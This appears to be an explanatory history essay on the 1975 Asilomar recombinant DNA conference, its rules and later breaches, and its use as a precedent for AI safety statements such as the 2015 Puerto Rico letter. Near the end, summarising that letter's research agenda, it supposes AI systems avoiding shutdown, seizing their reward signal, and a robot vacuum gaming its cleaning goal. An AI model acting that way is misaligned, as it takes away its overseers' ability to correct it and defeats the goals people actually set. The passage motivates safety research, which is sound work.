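# Scientists' consensus statements on AI safety and the precedent of the 1975 Asilomar conference

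## What happened at the 1975 Asilomar conference?

A consensus statement is a short text that a group of experts agrees to and signs publicly. Since 2015, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have issued several about the dangers of their own field. In some they ask for more work on safety, and in others they ask companies or governments to hold back. One, from 2023, is a single sentence about the risk of human extinction. The best-known precedent for these statements began in 1974, when a group of leading molecular biologists asked colleagues everywhere to stop certain genetic engineering experiments. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether and how the work could resume. Their recommendations became the basis of safety rules that American laboratories had to follow to receive federal research money.

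### A tumour virus and a gut bacterium

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms, which a host such as a bacterium can then copy. Researchers developed an easy way to make it in 1972 and 1973. Restriction enzymes cut DNA at particular sequences, and one of them, EcoRI, leaves "sticky" ends that join to any other ends cut by the same enzyme, whatever species the DNA came from. A researcher can cut open a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that a bacterium carries apart from its chromosome), let a foreign fragment join the cut ends, and put the ring back into a bacterium. The bacterium then copies the foreign gene each time it divides. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, or *E. coli*, a fast-growing bacterium that biologists had studied for decades and that also lives in the human intestine.

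Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, began work on joining DNA before the easy method existed. In 1971 his group was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus, and use the virus to carry them into animal cells. His graduate student Janet Mertz wanted to know whether bacteria would copy the viral DNA. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and makes human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. If its genes were put into *E. coli*, they would multiply in a bacterium that lives in people and swaps DNA with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. Researchers could also be exposed by accident, because many still sucked cultures into pipettes by mouth, with only a cotton plug in the way.

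Mertz described the plan on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, on Long Island, in June 1971. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object, telling him in effect to keep such genes out of "a bug that grows in your gut". According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a detailed history by a former director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Berg then consulted other biologists and told his group that autumn that they would postpone the bacterial part of the work. But according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg never intended to put the hybrids into bacteria. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) supports Fredrickson's account, and it would be odd for Berg to postpone a step he had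 not planned.

Pollack had no stake in the experiment, which probably helped him see the danger. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), which compares the episode with early work on AI safety, reports that he later said he would likely have rationalised the danger away if the work had been his own. Berg and others noticed the same habit in their colleagues, who tended to think their own experiments safer than other people's.

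### The letters of 1973 and 1974

With the new enzyme, EcoRI, the problem was no longer confined to one laboratory. Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, working with Stanley Cohen of Stanford, used it to join two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics, and *E. coli* copied the combined plasmid. Boyer described this in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small research meeting in New Hampshire. Berg's procedure had required many enzymes and considerable skill, but he later told Grace that the new one could be a high-school experiment.

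Two participants took their concerns to the chairs of the meeting, Maxine Singer of the NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale. On the last morning, the remaining participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. In the letter, Singer and Soll (1973) warned of viruses with "biological activity of unpredictable nature" and asked for a study committee. A smaller majority voted to make the letter public, and *Science* printed it that September.

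The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 17 April 1974. By Berg's recollection, the microbiologist Norton Zinder said that if they "had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do these experiments. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter published in *Science* on 26 July, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists throughout the world to join them in a moratorium, an agreed temporary halt. It covered new plasmids that might give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have, and any linking of DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria or in other viruses. The letter asked researchers only to weigh carefully any plans to join ordinary animal DNA to plasmids. It also asked the NIH to set up a committee to assess the hazards and write guidelines,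 and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

The signers conceded that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the halt would mean forgoing worthwhile experiments, some of which were their own. The eleven signers included James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, and Boyer and Cohen, whose method had prompted the concern. By one journalist's account, which Fredrickson cites, Cohen feared that a committee without a plasmid specialist would single out his field, threatened to write his own letter, and signed after Berg invited him to.

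A voluntary halt like this faces a collective action problem, because everyone gains from restraint but each laboratory gains by continuing while its rivals wait. The nearest precedent cited in Time's *Doomsday* was from 1939, when a handful of physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany. Yet Berg and Singer (1995) write in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that the moratorium was "universally observed", and later histories repeat the claim. Berg and Singer organised much of this, and nobody policed the halt, so the claim may mean only that no breach came to light. The evidence is firmer for particular people and institutions. Roy Curtiss, a bacterial geneticist at the University of Alabama, sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum pledging to stop his ongoing work on building new plasmids. A French government research agency imposed a similar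 halt through its grant reviews that summer.

### Four days in February 1975

The organisers chose the participants, and *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues) counts 155 of them: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the press. The journalists had agreed not to file stories until the conference ended. Apart from them and a few lawyers and officials, nearly everyone was a scientist, and many were doing recombinant DNA experiments or hoped to. In *Scientists to meet 50 years after conference that set limits* (Greenfieldboyce, 2025), Curtiss says the scientists were "essentially evaluating their own work", and critics have long objected to the absence of outsiders.

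David Baltimore, a virologist and one of the organisers, opened the meeting on Monday 24 February by excluding two subjects: the genetic engineering of human beings, and weapons. Berg told Grace that the participants had no control over germ warfare and that medical ethics would have crowded out the immediate question. Berg and Singer add that time was short and that such applications seemed a long way off. The meeting could then focus on which experiments needed which precautions, a question biologists could hope to answer in four days. Baltimore and Berg both came to think that the meeting succeeded because of this restriction. It also meant that any agreement would not address deliberate misuse, although one working group included a warning about military applications in its report.

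On Tuesday a working group on plasmids presented a long classification of experiments by danger, and the discussion grew heated. Watson, who had signed the moratorium letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without such restrictions. Singer immediately stood up and asked him what had changed in six months. Sydney Brenner, a biologist based in Britain, asked whether anyone there believed the work carried no hazard at all.

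Brenner also argued for biological containment, the idea that did most to ease the deadlock. Containment means keeping a hazard inside the place where people study it, and until then participants had mostly discussed physical barriers such as sealed rooms and safety cabinets. Brenner proposed also using bacteria, plasmids and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A group of specialists in one bacterial virus worked late that night and had a safer design on paper by morning. Biological barriers could win support both from people who feared an escape and from people who wanted to resume their experiments. The virologists' working group also changed its position. It had first proposed to carry on under existing rules for cancer viruses, though one member, Andrew Lewis of the NIH, dissented in writing because he wanted safer carriers first. A day later the group unanimously endorsed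 both physical and biological containment.

Lawyers spoke on Wednesday evening. Roger Dworkin, a law professor who had written to Berg asking to speak, explained negligence, strict liability and workers' compensation, and suggested that the US secretary of labor might have the final say over the scientists' rules. Berg recalled that some of the scientists "blanched", and he thought the session changed the outcome of the meeting quite dramatically. Fredrickson also described the scientists closing ranks after it. The scientists therefore feared lawsuits and outside regulation as well as an epidemic, and there is no good way now to separate the effects of these fears.

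The organisers spent that night writing a provisional statement. They expected to lose a vote on it and had meant to avoid one, but on Thursday morning Brenner asked the room to test a sentence: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Hands went up almost everywhere. After a morning of amendments, with the lunch bell ringing, Berg called for a show of hands on the whole text. Cohen protested that he could not support wording he had not seen. One count found about four hands against. Fredrickson's sources supply five names: Watson, Cohen, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, Waclaw Szybalski of Wisconsin and Philippe Kourilsky of the Pasteur Institute. (Watson and Lederberg were Nobel laureates. Grace calls Cohen one too, apparently confusing him with the Vanderbilt biochemist Stanley Cohen, who shared a prize in 1986.)

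The vote count probably overstates the agreement. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who thought most of those present knew too little about dangerous microbes, voted yes because he had not had time to consider all the issues. Cohen later said that people who disagreed had been afraid to say so, and Boyer remembered the week as "a nightmare". People voting by show of hands in front of senior colleagues will go along with more than they believe, though that may be enough for a safety rule.

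The statement that participants accepted was published in June as *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975). It allowed most research to resume, provided that containment matched the estimated risk on a four-level scale. A few experiments remained off limits, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of a culture that could make something harmful. The organisers had drafted a section on checking compliance but dropped it before publication, partly because the participants never discussed it. The main funder, the NIH, made compliance compulsory instead. On 28 February, the day after the vote, a new NIH advisory committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories, and in 1976 the NIH issued its own guidelines,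 which were binding on recipients of its funding.

### The model and its use in AI

The episode had four steps. Scientists warned about their own work, observed a moratorium, and met to settle the terms on which work could resume. An institution with power over laboratories then turned the result into specific rules and enforced them. The law professor Hank Greely, in Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars*, defines "an Asilomar" more narrowly, as a moratorium that scientists call for pending a meeting. Nearly 200 experts on deliberate intervention in the climate met at the same centre in 2010 under the label "Asilomar 2.0", but as far as Greely could tell, they did not expressly call for a halt to research.

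AI researchers borrowed the model in a similar way. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, brought AI researchers to the same conference centre for a meeting that produced the Asilomar AI Principles. The organisers chose the place and name to recall the 1975 conference, but nobody had stopped work beforehand. Other efforts share some of the steps without the name. A meeting in Puerto Rico in 2015 accompanied an open letter on research priorities. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month moratorium on training the largest models. The extinction statement two months later contained only a warning. The International Dialogues on AI Safety are Track II talks, held between experts from rival countries who do not formally represent their governments. They have proposed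 red lines, which are specific AI behaviours or uses that the signatories say nobody must ever allow.

Most of these statements are aimed, directly or through governments, at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A statement can affect such a company at three levels: people discuss it (attention), an institution takes up its content (adoption), or someone acts differently because of it (conduct). For example, a developer might adopt a statement's content by writing it into its safety framework, its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Attention is easy to find and adoption is recorded in documents, but either can occur without a change in conduct.

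Several kinds of evidence can show that a statement changed conduct, and the biologists left examples of each. The change should follow the statement closely and not already have been under way, as when the NIH committee acted within a day. Borrowed wording is also evidence, and that committee adopted the scientists' own text. Participants' testimony counts for most when it comes from people with no wish to praise the statement. Watson, who had voted against the rules, recalled that for a couple of years he "just thought about regulations, not about science". The evidence hardest to explain away is a sacrifice that nobody would otherwise have made, such as Curtiss's abandoned plasmids. Berg felt the burden too. When a television interviewer asked him in 1977 whether he regretted speaking out, he replied, according to the magazine Distillations, that it had been right "in that time and place"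 and that he did not know what he would answer if he had to do it over again. A signature that requires no sacrifice is much weaker evidence, since a company can promise to do what it already intended.

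## How did the 1975 recommendations change laboratory practice?

The Asilomar statement was not binding. Berg and colleagues urged scientists to use it as a guide until national bodies had written their own codes, and left each researcher to judge whether an experiment needed more protection than they proposed. The NIH gave it force in 1976 with guidelines that were much more detailed and let committees delay experiments.

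### Matching the safeguards to the risk

Researchers were to match containment to the estimated risk and plan it as part of the experiment. Berg and colleagues admitted that the estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first", and they expected to move experiments up or down the scale as evidence came in. Each of the four containment levels added to the requirements of the one before. The third column of the table covers the biological barriers, which are the host bacterium and the vector (the plasmid or virus that carries the foreign DNA into it).

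| Level of risk | Laboratory and working habits | Host and vector | Typical experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | No eating, drinking or smoking; laboratory coats; plugged or mechanical pipettes; prompt disinfection | No special requirement | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth; staff-only access; safety cabinets for work that throws up fine droplets | Existing ones, until safer ones arrive | Joining DNA from species that do not normally exchange genes |
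| Moderate | Gloves; filters on vacuum lines; air pressure kept low so that air flows into the room and not out | Weakened, so that they grow poorly outside the laboratory | Copying DNA from animal viruses, mammals or birds in bacteria |
| High | Airlocks; showers and changes of clothing; treatment of waste and exhaust air | Weakened and rigorously tested | Work that could produce a severe disease or ecological damage |

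The recommendations ranked DNA from mammals and birds as riskier than DNA from frogs and flies because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. Berg and colleagues considered the biological barriers most important and thought they could make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". A host proven to be safer could also justify a less elaborate laboratory, which gave researchers who wanted to avoid building work a reason to develop weaker bacteria.

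The experiment that started the argument, copying the DNA of an animal virus in *E. coli*, shows how the scheme worked. The July 1974 moratorium covered it. After Asilomar, the experiment stayed off limits if the virus was among the highly dangerous pathogens in the US government's classification. For any other animal virus, the researcher needed a moderate-risk laboratory, with the low-pressure room, the cabinets and the filters, and also a host and vector shown to grow poorly outside it. Those hosts and vectors were still under development in February 1975, so even a laboratory that had finished its building work would have had to wait.

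Researchers could begin some virus experiments without waiting for weakened hosts. If they had purified and characterised a piece of viral DNA, and could show that it came from a virus that causes no tumours, they could put it into an existing vector straight away in a moderate-risk laboratory. The same applied to the parts of a tumour virus that demonstrably do not make cells cancerous. Work on the harmless regions of SV40, the monkey virus that Berg had planned to use, could therefore go ahead while work on its tumour-causing region waited for a weakened host. Once safer hosts existed, work on the harmless pieces could move to a low-risk laboratory.

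Peterson reports that adapting Berg's laboratory for his planned recombinant DNA work had cost tens of thousands of dollars, and that some of the experiments would have required further adaptations under the strictest proposals at Asilomar.

### From recommendations to a condition of funding

The new NIH committee, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, had to turn four pages of principles into usable rules. Many biologists thought its first full draft, in the summer of 1975, was weaker than what they had agreed at Asilomar. Berg objected, and 48 biologists at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor signed a protest. Some of the people demanding stricter rules would have to work under them. A more cautious subcommittee rewrote the draft, and in December the full committee tightened it after several days of argument.

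Donald Fredrickson, who had become director of the NIH that July, also wanted the public to have a say. He revived an advisory panel and added members from outside biology, including ethicists, a judge and two college students. Environmental and civic groups were invited to its meetings. Some scientists disliked the idea and were also tired of waiting. Fredrickson later recalled a colleague's warning that they were "close to mutiny". He issued the guidelines in June 1976. Johnson, in an account of how recombinant human insulin became a commercial product, dates the end of the moratorium to that month, not to the vote at Asilomar, and Peterson also writes that experiments resumed in mid-1976. Although the conference had declared the pause over, it seems to have lasted two years in practice for many researchers.

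The guidelines graded laboratories from P1, an ordinary bench run with care, to P4, a sealed facility with airlocks and showers. They graded hosts and vectors separately. EK1 meant the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12. EK2 meant a strain that laboratory tests had shown to survive very poorly outside the laboratory, and EK3 meant one that had also passed tests in animals. Researchers looked up the combination of grades required for each kind of DNA.

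Under the NIH guidelines, the lead researcher supervised the staff's safety practices and had to report problems in writing. A university biosafety committee checked the laboratory, and the university signed an agreement with the NIH that the work would follow the guidelines. The national advisory committee, which met about four times a year, reviewed new hosts and vectors. If it approved one, the NIH director still had to certify it before anybody could use it.

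The NIH had no legal power to regulate research and too few staff to inspect laboratories, but it could withhold money, and most of the money for this research was federal. Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School had helped to write the guidelines, though he thought the dangers were imaginary. Through a freedom of information request, an environmental group found that the NIH held no signed agreement covering his experiments. The NIH suspended his recombinant DNA grants for five months while investigators there and at Harvard looked into the case. They concluded that he had followed the safety rules throughout. *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Cook-Deegan's paper for a US bioethics commission, describes the case as a bureaucratic tangle.

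### Did laboratories comply?

Grace repeats the claim that all researchers observed the 1974 moratorium. Cook-Deegan, who also examined the record, writes only that no violations are known, which is as much as the evidence supports. Grace quotes at length from Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a critical social history of the controversy. In the passages she quotes, Krimsky objects to the conference's narrow scope and the organisers' wish to hide disagreement, but he does not allege that anyone broke the moratorium.

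Other evidence makes it plausible that scientists widely observed the moratorium. Peterson describes how a commercial supplier sent restriction enzymes to Maxine Singer's laboratory with a printed notice forbidding their use in the experiments listed in the Berg letter. In Britain, where smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory in 1973 and killed two people, the Medical Research Council in effect banned those experiments. The moratorium was also fairly easy to keep. The Berg letter limited its list of experiments partly so that colleagues would accept it, and the moratorium lasted seven months before the conference replaced it with rules.

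Some breaches are known from the years after 1976, and the best documented took place at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). In early 1977 several groups were racing to clone the gene for insulin, which would be the first mammalian gene anyone had cloned. Herbert Boyer's laboratory at UCSF had built a new plasmid, pBR322, that made cloning much easier. In January the advisory committee approved it provisionally, subject to more data. Boyer phoned the news to his laboratory, somebody there told Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher in a neighbouring group, and Ullrich began to clone the rat insulin gene using the plasmid. He apparently did not know that an approved plasmid still needed certification. A colleague, Peter Seeburg, used the same plasmid to clone the gene for rat growth hormone.

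On 4 February Ullrich and others learned at a laboratory meeting that the director had not certified pBR322. They made no new clones after that, by the university's account, but they kept growing and examining the ones they had. In mid-March William Rutter, the head of the department, spoke to the deputy director of the NIH, and Ullrich destroyed the bacteria. The group then repeated the work with another plasmid, which the NIH certified in April, and announced its success at a press conference in May without mentioning the breach. Cook-Deegan considers the replacement technically inferior and less safe. The NIH certified pBR322 in July.

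The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that October that the researchers said they had destroyed the material as soon as they realised their mistake. But in December 1995, a federal judge deciding a patent dispute between the University of California and the drug company Eli Lilly found that they had knowingly broken the rules after 4 February, kept DNA from the forbidden clones, and used the data in their published paper and their patent. Rutter testified that he had told the NIH deputy director informally, so as "not to create a need to disclose". His colleague Howard Goodman, who was negotiating at the time with Genentech, a new biotechnology company, wrote "Lay low. Not approved." in his notes of one call.

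Walter Gilbert, the expert who traced the published data back to pBR322, had led a rival group at Harvard, and the university was appealing when Cook-Deegan wrote in 1997, so the finding calls for some caution. Still, Ullrich himself and the university's own expert agreed that one of the matches was very unlikely to be a coincidence. The inquiries of 1977 and 1978 ended without further action, but the affair is still odd evidence that the rules had force. Rutter and Goodman sent each other registered letters recording their joint decision to keep the DNA, apparently so that neither could later blame the other, and people don't usually take such precautions over a rule they feel free to ignore.

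Two more cases came to light in 1980. Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), treated two patients with thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. He removed blood-forming cells, exposed them to recombinant DNA and returned them to the patients. He had told both patients, and the hospital reviewers in Israel, that he would not use recombinant DNA. The day after the last treatment, UCLA's review board rejected his proposal. Cline resigned as head of his department and lost several grants, and for three years he had to attach the investigators' report to new applications for NIH funding. Most of the fault lay in his treatment of the patients. Cook-Deegan thinks the breach of the recombinant DNA rules would have seemed minor by itself, but he classes it as the only deliberate breach.

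Ian Kennedy's case at the University of California, San Diego, is closer to what the guidelines were for. Kennedy acknowledged accidentally cloning the wrong virus, in violation of the federal rules. According to The Michigan Daily's *Scientist responsible for faulty cloning suspended* (1980), the university suspended him for one day after someone stole a bottle of rabies vaccine virus from the laboratory he shared, and let him return once the laboratory was secure. The suspension seems to have been more a response to the theft than a punishment for the cloning. In October, Science News' *Gene-Splicer Quits UCSD* (1980) reported a departure, evidently his.

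Cook-Deegan counts two known violations of the guidelines but omits Kennedy's case. The way the cases surfaced gives a stronger reason to doubt that the record is complete. At UCSF, the chairman of the biosafety committee first heard of the insulin work as a rumour from a technician. The NIH office in charge of the guidelines apparently learned of it from a reporter for *Science*, six months after the deputy director did. Rumours among blood specialists and a story in the *Los Angeles Times* exposed Cline. Since the system relied on journalists to find violations in two of the most competitive and closely watched areas of biology, it probably missed some in areas that drew less attention. Still, the recorded breaches suggest that ordinary researchers took the rules seriously. After two postdoctoral researchers misunderstood a two-stage approval, clones were destroyed, work was repeated and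 the Senate held hearings.

### Companies outside the rules

Private companies that took no NIH money could legally ignore the guidelines, and many people expected them to. These companies had strong reasons to hurry. Genentech, which *Sources of Medical Technology* (1995) describes as a small start-up with no income, beat Harvard and UCSF in the competition to make human insulin. According to Johnson, work on the product began before federal guidelines for large-scale production existed.

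Yet Grace concludes that companies "apparently always" followed the guidelines, and more rigorously than most universities, because they had more money to spend on safety. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the advisory committee, gives this some support in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. Around 1980 Genentech and Eli Lilly voluntarily submitted their production plans to the committee, which had to decide whether to close its meetings to protect trade secrets.

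Grace attributes the companies' behaviour to social pressure, but they also had a strong commercial incentive. Peterson reports that Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary responsible for the NIH from 1977, had the Food and Drug Administration announce that it would approve products made with recombinant DNA only if their developers had followed the guidelines. Compliance was still legally voluntary, but a company that refused risked being unable to sell products such as insulin. It is hard to say how fully companies complied, since the NIH had no right to inspect private laboratories and the companies chose what to submit.

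### Cambridge, Congress and the loosening of the rules

Scientists had hoped that governing themselves would keep politicians out, but at first it drew them in. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the city council imposed its own moratorium on recombinant DNA research. It appointed a review board made up mostly of non-scientist residents, and public hearings followed. Early in 1977 the council lifted its ban and passed an ordinance that let the work proceed under the NIH guidelines, with health monitoring and some extra containment. Other cities also passed ordinances, which mostly added to the NIH rules instead of replacing them. Lay citizens who could have stopped the research roughly accepted the scientists' scheme, and this is evidence in its favour that the scientists' own vote could not provide.

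Most people in Washington thought a federal law was certain. Members of Congress had introduced two bills by March 1977, and fourteen more followed over the next few years. That month protesters at a National Academy of Sciences meeting sang "We shall not be cloned" and unfurled a banner quoting Hitler. None of the bills passed. Cook-Deegan lists several reasons: the advisory committee was working and had added non-scientists, biologists increasingly thought the risk of accidents was low, the first cloned genes made the benefits visible, and scientists lobbied hard. Berg gives more weight to the prospect of commercial products. Luck may also have played a part. The UCSF breach was unfolding in the same weeks as the debate but stayed private until September, and Cook-Deegan thinks that news of it could have produced a stricter law.

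The rules then loosened, as the people who wrote them had intended. Scientists reviewed the hazards at a series of workshops in 1977 and 1978 and generally concluded that the worst fears would not come true. From the end of 1978 the NIH moved experiments into lower categories and permitted some that it had previously prohibited. The committee expanded to 25 members, a third of them from outside science. Some of the people who had first asked for caution still found this too slow. Early in 1979 Singer complained that the committee was starting to resemble a "ponderous" regulatory agency, and by 1981 some of the Asilomar organisers wanted to make the whole code voluntary. Fredrickson and the committee's chairman kept it compulsory but relaxed it further. By about 1982 local committees were responsible for most of what remained.

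Walters blames the friction of the late 1970s more on the lack of a clear procedure for changing the first rules than on their strictness. Without one, a proposal to relax a rule could look like an attempt to break it.

### Safer laboratories and averted disasters

There is strong evidence that the recommendations changed laboratory practice. Researchers built containment rooms, bred weakened bacteria and waited for certificates, and a UCSF group close to a famous result did its experiment twice. Walters estimates that the field was delayed by two or three years at most. Fredrickson notes in the preface to his memoir that the rules, ironically, limited experiments so severely that they also made it harder to find out how large the risks were.

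The evidence that laboratories became safer in general is weaker. Fredrickson describes laboratories before 1975 where centrifuges were surrounded by a mist of *E. coli* and viruses were handled on open benches, often by biochemists with little training in microbiology. Berg and George Church, a Harvard geneticist who has worked in the field since about that time, both told Grace that better physical precautions were among the most important results of Asilomar. This is plausible because newcomers to the field had to learn procedures that microbiologists already knew, and those procedures help against any germ. But the claim rests on the memories of people in the field, including Berg, who ran the conference. Counts of laboratory infections before and after would be much better evidence. Church also thought that the new facilities were probably overkill for the kind of work Berg had been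 worried about.

Nobody can show that the rules prevented a disaster. Scientists have since carried out hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments, by Berg's estimate, without any documented harm to public health. They did most of these after the restrictions ended. Berg later said that "we overestimated the risks", though he still thought caution had been sensible given how little anyone knew. Grace agrees that the dangers were almost non-existent, and finds that scientists still dispute whether their predecessors should have known this at the time. She thinks the episode achieved its immediate aims, such as getting the halt observed and the guidelines adopted, but leaves open whether it would have worked against a real threat.

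Her reasons for doubt are good. Suppose that dangerous organisms escape about once a month and that precautions halve the rate. The precautions would halve the harm from an organism that causes stomach aches, but if a single escape could destroy civilisation, they would delay the disaster by only about a month. The biological barriers were also weaker than their designers believed. Biologists had disabled *E. coli* by removing a gene it needed to make an essential nutrient, so that it would starve outside the laboratory. Church and colleagues later found that such strains could survive on the contents of wild *E. coli* that had been broken open. Wild *E. coli* is plentiful in sewers and in the human gut, where an escaped strain would be likely to end up.

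The good record also covers only accidents. The organisers kept weapons off the agenda in 1975, and the guidelines for civilian laboratories did not address them. According to an account that Grace quotes, it emerged after the Soviet Union collapsed that weapons researchers there had used recombinant DNA to engineer viruses and bacteria resistant to existing drugs and vaccines.

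## What did the 2015 Puerto Rico meeting produce?

Forty years after Asilomar, the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer organisation founded in 2014, held a meeting on the future of AI in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Unlike Asilomar, it was not prompted by an alarming experiment, and nobody had stopped work beforehand. The meeting produced an open letter, a list of research questions and a grant programme of about $7 million.

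### Who came and what they discussed

Five of the eleven members of the scientific organising committee worked for companies: the three founders of DeepMind (the London AI company that Google had bought a year earlier), Google's research director Peter Norvig, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. The other six were professors, among them Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who wrote the standard AI textbook with Norvig. The 79 participants also included Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever (a Google researcher who helped to found OpenAI that December), and Google's chief lawyer. Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who attended, had recently published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that far surpass people and might escape their control. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also attended, had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit that had worked on that danger for years. Another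 participant was Katja Grace, whose study of the 1975 conference came out the same year.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was the meeting's only funder, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). He had also co-founded both organisers, the institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The institute spent about 5% of its $2.9 million for the year on conferences, mainly this one, so the meeting probably cost less than $150,000.

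The organisers admitted no journalists, and participants could share what a speaker had said only with that speaker's permission. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives the purpose as candid discussion. Many speakers released their slides, but the arguments stayed private. Asilomar had admitted the press, which is partly why historians can say who voted against its final text.

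The Puerto Rico organisers, unlike those at Asilomar, had no rules to agree on, so they could plan a wide programme. Sessions covered jobs and the economy, how and when anyone might build human-level AI, and the law on self-driving cars and military systems. On Sunday evening Musk, Bostrom and others discussed whether an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves far beyond human ability, was science or fiction. Few people seem to have thought the matter urgent. According to an account published that month by CRASSH, a humanities research centre at Cambridge, human-level AI was "still decades away, or possibly even centuries".

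### The open letter

The letter came out on 11 January with just over 70 signers, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). Its four paragraphs are mostly about the progress and promise of AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) recommends more research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", and explains the phrase in one clause: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The nearest thing to a warning is a mention of "potential pitfalls", and the words "risk", "danger" and "safety" do not appear.

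About 8,600 people had signed the letter by the end of 2015, and 11,251 by September 2026. They included Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both pioneers of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Yudkowsky and the geneticist George Church also signed. The signatories disagreed widely about how dangerous AI was, and the letter did not require them to settle the question. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who led the Future of Life Institute, later praised the Asilomar AI Principles that followed, and conceded in the institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) that the 2015 letter "merely spoke in vague terms".

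The letter called for research and did not ask anyone to stop, delay or check anything. Its closest counterpart in biology is therefore the 1973 letter from the Gordon Conference, which requested a committee to study the hazards, rather than the rules of 1975. The AI letter was still somewhat weaker, because Singer and Söll had named a hazard and written to a body that could act on it. The AI letter had no particular addressee, and a company could sign it without slowing its work.

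In July 2015, some of the same researchers, including Russell, launched a second letter with the institute. This one called for a ban, but on offensive autonomous weapons rather than on their own work. More than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed it.

### The research agenda

The document attached to the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), has more substance. It sets out questions for the near future and then for a time when machines might outperform people at most mental tasks. Participants in the meeting had commented on the draft. Daniel Dewey was a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford.

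Many of the short-term questions concern law and economics. One is what liability rules would let society have safer self-driving cars. If these cars halved the roughly 40,000 deaths on American roads each year, manufacturers might face 20,000 lawsuits over the remaining deaths and get no credit for the 20,000 lives saved. Another question is whether anyone can define autonomy precisely enough to ban autonomous weapons, and whether such a ban could be enforced.

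The computer science questions are grouped under verification, validity, security and control. Verification means proving that a system meets a formal requirement. The proof has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". A verified system can still do harm if φ is false in the real world or ψ was the wrong requirement, and validity research deals with both failures. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, when the designer should have asked for a clean floor. If the robot can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again.

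The long-term questions use the same four headings but assume a much more capable system:

- A system that picks the best actions for completing a task has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it could not then finish. Can designers choose its goals so that it accepts shutdown or correction? The document uses the word "corrigible" for systems that do.
- Nobody can write down everything people value, and a capable system trained by reward may learn to seize control of the reward signal. Could it instead infer what people want by watching what they do? This approach is called inverse reinforcement learning.
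- If a system rewrites itself, how can it be sure that the new version is safe? By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot prove its own consistency, so the obvious method, in which each version proves its successor trustworthy, breaks down.

### Objections and replies

Russell and colleagues report that unnamed critics had called the agenda "anti-AI". They "vigorously contest" the label, arguing that AI researchers have a duty to make sure their work has good effects. Researchers who fear that their field will lose funding or reputation might well react this way to talk of pitfalls, and the letter's cheerful wording looks like an attempt to avoid that reaction.

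Many researchers also doubted that the long-term problems were real. A panel that the main American AI society convened in 2008 and 2009 reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, though it still wanted more research on how to understand and check complex systems. Russell and colleagues answered that the chance of human-level AI need only be more than negligible to justify research, just as people insure their homes without expecting a fire. They added that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Rutherford's mistake shows only that confident experts can be wrong, as many confident AI optimists have been too. The insurance argument is better, but it can justify a modest research budget without justifying a moratorium, which would cost far more.

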